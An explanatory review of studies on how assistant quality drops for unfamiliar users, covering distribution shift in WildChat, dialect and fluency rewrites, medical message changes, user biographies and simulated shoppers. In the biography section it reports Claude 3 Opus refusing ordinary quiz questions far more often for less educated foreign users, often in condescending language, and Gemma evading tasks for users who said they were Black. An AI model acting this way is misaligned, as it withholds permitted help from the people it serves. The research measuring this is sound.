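Each of the 192 settings paired training prompts from one condition with test prompts from another. The settings drew on 27 training sets, each with 10,000 prompts (5,000 for places) and the answers OpenAI's models gave. Training each of the three base models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on every set produced 81 outsider models. In each setting, GPT-4o compared outsider and oracle on 100 test prompts.

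They compared 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 test prompts in each setting, using embeddings from the model under test. They also compared 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection to find the scores expected without any shift. Lower scores mean more shift on all three measures in this table. The last three columns give the outsider's results.

| Split | Settings | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost | Won | Tied |
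|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 72 pairs | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | | | |

All three measures show the largest shift between places and the smallest between user groups, but they are less consistent on the size of the shift. With Llama3-8B's embeddings, the average Δ-score over time was 0.496, which is almost no shift, while Qwen2.5-14B's embeddings gave 0.405 for the same splits. MAUVE varied much less between models, from 0.51 to 0.55.

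The perplexity figures are hard to interpret. The averages range from 0.0075 to 0.0186, but the paper's formula can't produce a value below 1, so they must measure something else. By this measure, user groups are also slightly closer together than random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining had made the models familiar with all the prompts.

### Reading the loss rates

The headline loss rate of 73% averages very different results, and it would have been lower if the study had included more time splits. It also needs a baseline, because even a model as good as its oracle would lose many contests. At the tie rate seen in the time splits, two equally good models would each lose about 41% of contests. The non-oracle models lost 44% in those splits, so a delay of months made them only slightly worse.

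Seegmiller and Preum report that shift and loss both increased with the delay between training and test prompts. The increase in loss can't have been large, though. For each base model, the loss rates in the time settings had a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is roughly the variation a sample of 100 prompts would produce by chance.

By contrast, models trained on a different user group or place from the test prompts lost 98% of comparisons between user groups and 99% of those between places, excluding ties. A few poor training sets can't explain this, because each condition supplied training data in some settings and test prompts in others. A training set with generally better answers should also have helped its model win on prompts from other groups or places, and almost none did.

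### Whether distance predicts loss

Within a single kind of split, models sometimes lost more contests when the new prompts were further from the training prompts. Prompts from California and Tokyo were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and a model trained on one lost 77% of contests on the other instead of the usual 88%. This pattern did not hold across kinds of split. The time splits also averaged 0.54, but models lost only 44% of contests on them. MAUVE was 0.61 for user groups and 0.05 for places, yet models lost almost the same share of contests on both, 87% and 88%.

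A developer would need to know what kind of shift produced a MAUVE score from LENS before using the score to estimate how much an assistant's performance will drop.

Earlier studies disagree on how well the divergence between domains predicts a drop in performance. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures over 130 changes of domain in three older language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, and found that the measures reliably indicated a drop. Calderon and colleagues found much weaker links. For models given a few examples in the prompt, domain divergence never correlated above 0.26 with either the source drop or the target drop. For fine-tuned models, the correlation with the target drop was 0.73 in sentiment analysis but only 0.02 in question answering.

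Performance can even drop less on data that is further from the training data. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors that had learned to spot AI-written text from ChatGPT's output on text from other models. By all three measures of distance in embedding space, the detectors tended to lose less accuracy on models further from ChatGPT.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) suggests one reason for the disagreement. It examines how to predict how much a model gains from seeing specialised text during pretraining. When only the overlap with Japanese text varied, all five similarity measures, including MAUVE, tracked the gain closely. When the comparison was between music, chemistry and mathematics, the measures gave different results for which subject was closest to the general training text. Only the model's prediction error on each subject after fine-tuning put all three in the right order.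 Distance measures may therefore work well for tracking gradual changes in one factor but poorly for comparing different kinds of change.

### The oracles were not equally strong

Part of the mismatch in LENS comes from its design, which gave the time oracle a smaller advantage than the other oracles. For a test on month 5, one outsider learned from months 0 to 2, while the oracle learned from a random sample of months 0 to 5. The months are equal in size, so about half of the oracle's examples came from the same months as the outsider's, and only about a sixth came from month 5. For user groups and places, all of the oracles' examples came from the condition under test.

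The loss over time is low partly because the two models were trained on similar data. It measures how much a developer gains by refreshing a training set while keeping the old material. Testing how far prompts had changed by month 5 would require an oracle trained only on data from month 5.

The oracles for groups and places had a further advantage, because the same heavy users could supply both the oracles' training prompts and the test prompts. Manual review of prompt pairs turned up variations on one template several times. The outsider was not trained on those users' requests, so some of the loss may reflect unfamiliarity with a few individuals rather than with a whole group.

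People repeat themselves even without templates. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied how people phrase requests in WildChat and found that habits of expression form within the first three to five conversations, according to Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*.

A control could show how much it matters that a model was trained on the same users it is tested on. An evaluator would train two models on separate samples of users from the same group, then test both on prompts from the users in one sample. Any difference between the models' results would come from training on those particular users, because both samples come from the same group. LENS does not include this control. It uses 72 random pairs as a baseline for its distance measures but doesn't train models on them, so they provide no baseline for its loss rates.

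Without that baseline, the 87% and 88% are best read as upper estimates of the effect of unfamiliarity with a group or place. The true effect could still be large, because repeated users may not fully explain a loss as lopsided as 98% of decided contests.

### Who the WildChat users are

WildChat is useful here because it records each conversation's time, location and hashed IP address, which can stand in for a user. But an IP address is a poor substitute for an account, partly because a whole office may share one. In a later release, WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson discarded addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or had more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses, but they accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Seegmiller and Preum do not describe a similar filter.

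A few busy addresses could easily supply most of the prompts from a place with only 5,000 training prompts. The LENS paper prints two prompts from the most typical tenth of Pennsylvania's training prompts, and both ask for a script about college sports. Both Massachusetts examples ask for "vividly detailed" stories. Two examples per place prove little, but they look more like the hobbies of a few people than differences between states. If so, the MAUVE score of 0.05 mostly measures the distance between individuals.

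WildChat's users are also unusual as a group. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, using GPT-4o-mini to sort conversations by subject and purpose. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. WildChat's mix of subjects and purposes was closest to that of Copilot's most active users, so a test based on WildChat may be a poor measure of how well an assistant serves occasional users.

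The later release runs to July 2025 and would add newer models such as GPT-4o and o1 to a repeat of LENS, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes. However, Hicke and Tomlinson found that much of the later traffic consisted of identical templates for jobs such as translation, apparently sent by software, so they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. An evaluator who kept that data could mistake the arrival of a few automated scripts for a change in how people use assistants.

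### Drift in a deployed assistant

Prompts to Copilot, a large commercial service, changed between April and September 2024. Simple factual queries fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, and user messages became more complex. Developers can use category shares like these to see what has changed, which they can't do with a MAUVE score. However, the shares depend on correct labels and can't reveal a change that cuts across the categories.

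Most of the drift in Copilot messages came from new users who behaved differently from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users and found that most barely changed. The complexity of a person's messages rose by 6% to 10% over their time on the service, while the change in the whole population was about three times as large. For WildChat, Seegmiller and Preum instead suggest that prompts became longer and more detailed in later months because people had learned to ask for more.

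In that service, then, use changed over time largely because the mix of users changed. A developer who sees distances rise from month to month should calculate them separately for new and returning users. If distances have risen only for new users, the next step is to test how well the assistant serves them, because Hicke and Tomlinson measured changes in use, not the quality of the answers. Their one measure of success was whether the user's task was completed, which even people found hard to judge, with two human annotators agreeing on only 62% of a sample.

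### From small specialised models to frontier assistants

LENS is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on prompts from its own customers. If the company expands to a new group, it should collect some of that group's prompts and test a retrained model, even if the distance scores are low. It should also test a general-purpose model of the same size. LENS compared specialised models only with each other, so it can't show whether a general-purpose model would have served the new users better than a model trained on other users' prompts.

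A larger model may not remove the problem, but LENS provides only weak evidence of this. Qwen2.5-14B lost 89% of its contests between user groups, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 88%. But each model faced an oracle of its own size, so the 14B model may have given much better answers than the 7B model and still lost as often.

The loss rates don't apply to frontier assistants, the most capable general models. Developers tune these assistants on a far wider range of requests than 10,000 prompts from one group, then add preference training, which LENS left out. Most of their conversations also continue after the first answer, but LENS stopped there. WildChat contains answers from such models, since OpenAI's general models served every group and place in the collection. LENS trained on those answers but did not compare their quality across users.

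## Testing unfamiliar users by changing the prompt

The LENS comparisons mix the effect of how people write with the effect of what they ask for. To separate the two, an evaluator can give a model the same request twice, changing only the wording or only what the prompt says about the person asking. If the answers get worse, the change is the likely cause. This paired-prompt design takes little work because the evaluator can reuse an existing test and its answer key, and it doesn't require an oracle or access to the training data.

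### What a pair can show

Suppose a model answers n questions in standard English and then the same questions in a dialect. Write b for the number it gets right only in standard English and c for the number it gets right only in the dialect. The remaining questions have the same result both times and cancel out:

degradation gap = (b − c) / n

With 1,000 questions, b = 80 and c = 30, the gap is 5 percentage points. Harder questions can't explain it, because the model answered the same ones both times. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Its standard error, roughly the amount by which chance moves it, is

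√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here comes to 1.0 point. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, and scores of 85% and 80%, it would be 1.7 points. Two of the studies below use McNemar's test, which treats the 110 questions whose result changed as coin tosses and works out how often a fair coin would land as unevenly as 80 to 30.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Running the original prompt twice shows how many results would have changed without the edit.

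The main thing a pair leaves out is that real groups ask for different things. The gap between two groups has two parts:

total gap =
[old requests in old wording − old requests in new wording]
+ [old requests in new wording − new requests in new wording]

A paired test measures only the effect of wording the same requests differently. Suppose a shop's assistant succeeds on 90% of its familiar customers' requests, 84% of the same requests in a new group's dialect, and 70% of the requests that the new group actually sends. The paired test finds 6 points of the 20-point gap. The other 14 come from requests that weren't in the test.

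Rewriting prompts also doesn't capture how real users adapt. A customer may notice a misunderstanding and rephrase, or may already have learned to avoid dialect with machines. Results from live shoppers on τ-Bench therefore aren't interchangeable with results from rewritten questions.

### Questions rewritten by dialect speakers

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven existing tests of coding, mathematics, logic and planning. People with a computing background rewrote the coding questions. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAVE checked that they kept the essential facts. In the resulting benchmark, ReDial, both versions of each question have the same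 right answer.

The researchers tested 13 models between September and December 2024. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 |

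Most of GPT-4o's loss came from 240 planning problems, in which the model had to work out how long a set of steps would take when some could run at the same time. GPT-4o solved 78.3% of these in standard English and 31.2% in AAVE. Since they make up a fifth of the benchmark, they account for about 9 points of the 11.6-point overall gap. When the prompt told GPT-4o to think step by step, it solved 66.2% of the AAVE versions, and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. On coding, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better in AAVE than in standard English. To estimate how much a dialect lowers accuracy for its users, a developer would need to know which tasks they bring.

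Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase the question in standard English before answering. This generally raised scores on both the AAVE and standard versions, but the AAVE scores stayed below the original standard-English scores. The answers also became longer, so they cost more to produce.

Some of the errors may have occurred because the two versions of a prompt were not equally clear. One coding prompt in AAVE gave the name of the function to write, and GPT-4o treated the name as part of a general description. Testing programmers who speak AAVE on the same prompt would settle this. If they make the same mistake, the AAVE version is less clear than the original.

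### Questions rewritten by rule

Hiring speakers of each dialect is slow. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) instead rewrites standard English automatically, using a linguistic atlas that records which grammatical features occur in each variety of English and how common they are. The rewriting rules cover features such as pronouns, negation and verb tense. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". The right answers stay the same, so an evaluator can convert any existing English test.

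In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used these rules to convert three multiple-choice tests into six varieties of English. They tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2024 or earlier. In standard English, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Its score fell by 1.7 to 2.8 points in Appalachian, Southern, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, its score fell by at most 1.6 points in any variety.

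For Chicano English the reported loss on MMLU is much larger, 6.1 points, but most or all of the excess comes from comparing scores on different sets of questions. The rules changed only 6,772 of the questions for that dialect, and the paper compares the score on these with a standard-English score on 11,672. The paper also calculates that GPT-4o-mini kept 95.2% of its correct answers when the questions changed to Chicano English. The model's standard-English score on those 6,772 questions was therefore at most 68.7%, which means that they were harder than the rest and that the true loss was at most 3.3 points.

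The paper's headline of "up to a 20% reduction in accuracy" rests on that other calculation, which keeps only the questions a model got right in standard English. In terms of the formula above, it counts b and ignores c. Gemma-2B, for example, scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard and Singaporean English. Yet in Singaporean English it missed 21.6% of the questions it had got right in standard English, so it must have got about as many others right that it had previously missed. Blind guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so many of Gemma's correct answers were probably lucky guesses that it couldn't reliably repeat when the questions were reworded.

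Pan and colleagues prefer the second figure because it isolates cases where the model could evidently answer the question but failed a dialect speaker. That is reasonable for a strong model that seldom guesses. For a weak model, the figure mostly measures instability, so an evaluator would do better to report b and c separately.

An evaluator can apply rules one at a time, which is a clear advantage over human rewriting. Three rules caused much of the drop in performance: using "it" where standard English has "there", leaving out "is" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". On questions where one of these applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the full dialect. Dropping "the", which barely changes the MAUVE score, rarely hurt performance.

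But grammar rules capture only part of how people write. When Lin and colleagues applied AAVE grammar rules to the standard half of ReDial, models' performance dropped less than it did on the versions written by AAVE speakers, even with the rules at full strength. The speakers had also changed phrases, such as writing "wrap it up" for "encode the answer", which no grammar rule would do. A rule-based test is therefore more likely to understate the gap for real speakers than to overstate it.

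The method has since spread beyond English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) tests whether models give stable and correct answers across equivalent dialect forms of Vietnamese, and cites a similar test in five Arabic dialects.

### Requests at set levels of English

Exam questions don't closely resemble what most people ask of an assistant, which is often to write something. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) built a dataset called FABLE from real writing requests in WildChat and ShareLM, another collection of conversations that users agreed to share. They had a model, Qwen3-32B, translate each Chinese request into English at several levels of fluency.

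The levels come from a rubric that teachers use to grade essays by learners of English. It has five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (grammar and sentence construction) and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Each is scored from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). A translation might have good vocabulary and terrible spelling, or the reverse. One request at the lowest level on all five begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". FABLE has 190,911 such variants.

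Next, 34 open-weight models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, each answered the same random sample of 5,000 variants. An LLM judge, whose scores agreed only moderately with people's, rated every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a regression:

quality = a + β₁·content + β₂·vocabulary + β₃·language use + β₄·mechanics + β₅·log₁₀(model size) + controls

The regression leaves out organisation because it was too closely tied to the other dimensions to separate their effects. Each β is the change in quality that goes with one more point on a dimension when the others stay fixed. β was between 0.04 and 0.14 for the four fluency dimensions, with content and mechanics at the upper end. It was about 0.21 for model size, which is the gain from a model ten times larger.

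A one-point increase on a single dimension therefore has a smaller effect than a tenfold increase in model size. But people who struggle with English tend to struggle with several dimensions at once. A one-point increase on all four adds 0.26 to 0.46 in total. If the effect is the same at every level, going from the bottom of the scale to the top on all four would add roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

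The regression behind this headline result pools 5,000 variants of many different requests instead of comparing pairs, so a high content score may partly reflect a request that was detailed and easy to satisfy in the original Chinese. The regression also controls for answer length, which could instead make it understate the harm from a clumsy prompt. If a clumsy prompt gets a shorter answer, and the answer is worse because it's short, the regression removes that part of the harm.

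Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis. They found pairs of Chinese prompts with similar meanings, translated the two prompts in each pair at different levels of fluency, and related the difference in answer quality to the differences in fluency. Higher scores for content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers. Organisation made almost no difference, and higher scores for language use, meaning better grammar, were now associated with slightly worse answers when the other four scores were equal.

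Good grammar is unlikely to harm an answer. The result probably arises because the five scores rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate in a regression that includes all five, as this one did. The analysis also used only three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B), none of them among the 34. The matched pairs support the claim that less fluent prompts get worse answers, but they don't show which part of fluency matters.

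FABLE may also not hold the request fixed. To produce the lowest level of content, the researchers told the translating model to make the ideas vague, off-topic or too thin to evaluate. The judge compared the answer with a good translation of the original request, so a model could lose points for missing a detail that its own prompt lacked. Human ratings of 100 translations are reassuring. They averaged 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, with no sign that lower content levels scored worse. But 100 is a small sample, and content had one of the larger effects.

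The models' answers tended to match the prompt's organisation, vocabulary and depth of ideas, but mostly didn't copy its spelling or grammar mistakes. This matters to anyone who uses an assistant to make up for weak English, because a poorly organised request for an email may produce an email that is spelled perfectly but just as poorly organised.

FABLE's disfluency is synthetic, and a model asked to imitate a learner may not make the mistakes that learners make. Chinese is also its only source language, and Spanish or Arabic speakers make other mistakes. The tests stop at the first answer. Later turns might make up for a worse first answer, although the researchers point out that having to ask again is itself a burden on the user.

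### Typing errors and tone in medical messages

In medicine, the direction of a change in advice matters as much as its size. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine kinds of non-clinical change to patients' messages, chosen to represent six vulnerable patient groups, and compared models' treatment advice before and after. In MIT News, Gourabathina argues that failing to recommend a visit to a patient who needs one does far more harm than recommending an unnecessary visit. Comparing only the overall share of patients sent to a doctor can hide this harm. If a change in tone switches the advice for 50 patients in 1,000 from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" and for another 50 the other way, the share stays the same, but 50 people who may need care are no longer told to seek it.

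Many medical questions have no answer key, and a changed recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake. One solution is to give clinicians the same altered messages as the models. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) does this with 800 clinical texts, collecting 7,200 readings by clinicians and 28,800 by language models. It alters the patient's gender, the style of the text or its format. Clinicians and models then judge whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they need further resources.

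According to MIT News, the researchers found in follow-up work that the changes in the earlier study didn't affect human clinicians' accuracy. This is good evidence that the altered messages still contained the information a reader needed, and that the inconsistency came from the models. The models were also more inconsistent in conversation than with single messages, so a test with one fixed prompt may overrate a chatbot that talks to patients.

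The models were sometimes more consistent than clinicians. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, replacing a case description with a language model's summary shifted clinicians' decisions but not the models'. A summary can drop or play down a symptom, so the clinicians may have been right to change their decisions. Unlike a typing error, a summary can change the request itself, and then comparing responses to the two versions isn't a fair test of consistency.

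### Telling the model who is asking

The other kind of paired test keeps the question the same and changes the information about the user in the prompt. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026, preprint 2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara placed a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions included 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ. They tested early-2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and ran each test four times.

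On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when the prompt included no biography. To isolate the effect of education, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these pairs.

| Model | Test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
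|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's SciQ score was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one. For the Iranian users, the gap was 25.5 points. GPT-4's scores barely changed. Llama's SciQ scores fell sharply with every biography, and were lower for educated Americans than for less educated ones. This looks more like a small model handling a longer prompt poorly than a reaction to the user's education.

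Llama appears to do 14 points worse for less educated Americans than with no biography, but it does 7 points better for them than for educated Americans. Only the second comparison isolates education, because both prompts contain a biography.

Each condition in the table uses a single biography, so all 1,000 science questions for less educated Iranians were asked with the same one. Claude scored 69% on SciQ with that biography, but about 80% with two others of less educated Iranians, a man and a woman. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, and report no systematic difference from generated ones. However, Llama scored 67% on SciQ with the generated biography of an educated American and about 90% with those adapted from real people. An evaluator who wants to make claims about a group would need dozens of biographies for it, and should treat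 each biography, rather than each question, as one observation.

Refusals account for part of Claude's drop in performance, since a refusal counts as a failure. Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when the prompt included no biography. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for educated foreigners, so neither trait alone raised it much. GPT-4 refused 0.03% of questions from less educated foreign users, and Llama refused 1.83%. The researchers judged Claude's language condescending or mocking in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users.

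The examples in the preprint suggest two different causes. In one, Claude plainly used the biography to decide what the user should hear, telling him that a question lay outside his life experience and adding, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." In other cases, it seems to have treated the biography as a role to play. Asked about investing, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt was just the biography followed by the question, with no label showing whose biography it was. An assistant would probably be less likely to make this second mistake if its notes about a user were clearly labeled, so the figures may overstate the effect of such notes.

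All three models are more than two years old, and these figures should not be applied to their successors. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, in which real ChatGPT users entered the test prompts themselves and performance again fell when the model had personal information. This is evidence that personalisation lowers performance in general, but not that the drop is larger for less educated users.

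Haq and Saldías (2026) ran a related test in *Dialect vs Demographics* on two open models from 2025, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models had to complete Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects for users who stated their race or nationality or gave the instruction in dialect. Gemma failed more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White. Nearly all of these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than outright refusals. Qwen had no such failures.

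A stated identity can still affect newer models, but the effect depends heavily on the model. The evidence is thin, because Haq and Saldías used one template for each condition, and a quirk of wording could produce such a difference. Gemma failed about as often with an instruction in AAVE as with a plain one in standard English and no biography, which suggests that most of the effect came from leaving out the biography. Haq and Saldías instead describe dialect as a way round the model's safety training.

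### Unfamiliar language or a stated identity

FABLE and the biography experiments can both count as tests of how models handle non-native users, but they measure different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. FABLE's prompts don't identify the user, and the difficulty is in the request itself. The biography experiments use questions in clear standard English that the model answers correctly when the prompt doesn't describe the user.

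The two problems also have different remedies. A model that misreads unfamiliar English needs more training on it or needs to clarify what the user meant. If the model instead changes its answer because of who is asking, it has already interpreted the question correctly, so adding more dialect to its training data may not help, but withholding the notes about the user might solve the problem.

Some of the biographies used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues combine a stated identity with unfamiliar language. For example, Alexei, the less educated non-native speaker, introduces himself in broken English. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs four conditions, with standard wording and dialect each tested with and without a stated identity. For example, an assistant might succeed 90% of the time with standard wording and no identity, 84% with dialect alone, 86% with identity alone and 74%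 with both. Dialect alone lowers success by 6 points and identity alone by 4, but together they lower it by 16, which is 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects. An evaluator who tested each one only separately would miss this extra drop. Haq and Saldías tested dialect and stated identity separately but never together.

Even four conditions don't fully separate the two, because a model can guess a user's background from the writing. It would help to compare the dialect with text that is equally hard to read but carries no such hint. Lin and colleagues did this by adding typing errors to the standard-English questions in ReDial until their perplexity exceeded that of the AAVE versions. Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium still did worse on AAVE than on misspelled text of similar perplexity. The models may have reacted to the presumed speaker, or they may have misunderstood some AAVE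 phrases. The researchers' review of the errors supports the second explanation, since it traced many of them to double negatives, unclear comparisons and instructions that the models mistook for statements.

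## Testing unfamiliar users with real and simulated people

A rewritten prompt contains all the facts in the original, but a live customer may leave some out. She may forget to say she wants her refund on a gift card, or take "your exchange is pending" for a refusal. She may notice the assistant has picked the wrong lamp, and correct it or give up. A test that ends with the first answer can't detect any of this. Some groups may run into these problems more often than others, so two groups can do equally well on paired prompts and still get different results in practice.

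Researchers have compared real people with user simulators in shopping and in medicine, and in both cases the simulator missed much of what went wrong when real people were the users.

### Shoppers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues, who found the 11-point gap between dialects on τ-Bench, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They aimed for about 40 people per group, with a separate American group for each dialect and age band. In the other three countries they recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

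Each participant did four of the 18 tasks with the GPT-4o assistant, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones. In one of the easiest tasks, the customer had to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, have the difference put on a gift card, and find out the amount. Participants used their own words but could not make up facts. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that people would behave like themselves.

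The table gives the assistant's success rate with each group. The last column shows how far the simulated customers' results were from that group's, using a measure explained below.

| Group | Age | Success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) | 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
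| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The gap between dialects grows from 8.2 points among the youngest participants to 18.7 among the oldest. Only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over took part, so the 18.7 figure could be off by a dozen points either way, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap (p = 0.001).

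The study found no significant differences between countries. This is weak evidence that none exist, because with about 160 conversations per country, the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 points. All participants also described their English as at least proficient, so the sample didn't include the people most likely to struggle.

The two dialect groups also differed in race, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between them. The groups differed most in how often GPT-4o took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right item for the wrong version. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. The wrong details could have entered at any point between the instructions and the database. The two groups' conversations were nearly identical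 in length, politeness and number of questions, so terse or impatient customers are a poor explanation for the gap.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty, to decide who was at fault. With people, they blamed the user alone in 62.2% of cases and GPT-4o alone in 24.5%. With simulated customers, the shares were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend most of their effort on getting GPT-4o to carry out clear requests, and too little on getting it to check what the customer meant. The percentages for people pool all the groups, so they don't show whose mistakes explain the dialect gap.

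τ-Bench itself decides what counts as a failure, by checking whether the database ends up in exactly the expected state and whether the assistant gave the required information. Customers often disagree with it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customer in 165 shopping and airline tasks and then rated the result. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can be wrong about this, since someone who can't see the database won't know that the assistant charged the wrong card. But the check can also reject a solution that the customer was happy with, so an 11-point gap in τ-Bench scores need not mean an 11-point gap in satisfaction.

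### Calibration between simulated and real users

The assistant succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers on these tasks and 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, which makes the simulator look like an excellent stand-in for them. Averages can agree by accident, however. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compared results at each of the six levels of difficulty, adapting a measure that usually shows whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

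calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people on tasks at level i, sᵢ is the success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

Suppose there are three levels with equal weights. The assistant succeeds with simulated users 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and with people 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. Both averages are 50%, but the absolute differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 40/3, or about 13.3 points.

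The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, despite the matching averages, and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. Simulated customers made the hardest tasks look too hard and some tasks of medium difficulty look too easy. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of American users on tasks it never completed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on tasks it completed 60% of the time with simulated customers.

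Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. A task that normally succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs. It is then placed in the 0% level, and real people seem to succeed on it more often than the simulator does.

Results also vary from one sample of people to the next. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* compared batches of human participants and found a calibration error of 8.1 points between them. The error was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the simulator, and it ranged from 10.2 to 22.0 with the 15 other simulators in the main results. These figures aren't comparable with the 11.7 and 20.3 because they come from a different assistant and a different grouping of tasks. But they suggest that the best simulators can reproduce success rates for a general pool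 of American participants almost as well as another batch of participants would.

The larger calibration error for AAVE speakers partly reflects the success gap. If every level has the same weight, the calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the two averages. That difference is 10.6 points (50 − 39.4) for AAVE speakers, about half of their calibration error, and 0.6 points for speakers of Standard American English.

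For measuring degradation, it matters most whether the simulator is wrong by the same amount for both groups. Call the simulated success rate minus the real one the simulator's excess. Then

simulated gap = true gap + (excess for reference users − excess for new users)

An excess that is the same for both groups cancels out, so even a simulator that is far too easy could measure the gap correctly. For the two dialects, the simulated gap equals the true gap plus the difference between the two excesses, or 0 = 11.2 + (−0.6 − 10.6). The simulated gap is zero because the same simulated customers represented both groups. A simulator whose instructions include nothing about who the user is will always produce a gap of zero, whatever the true gap.

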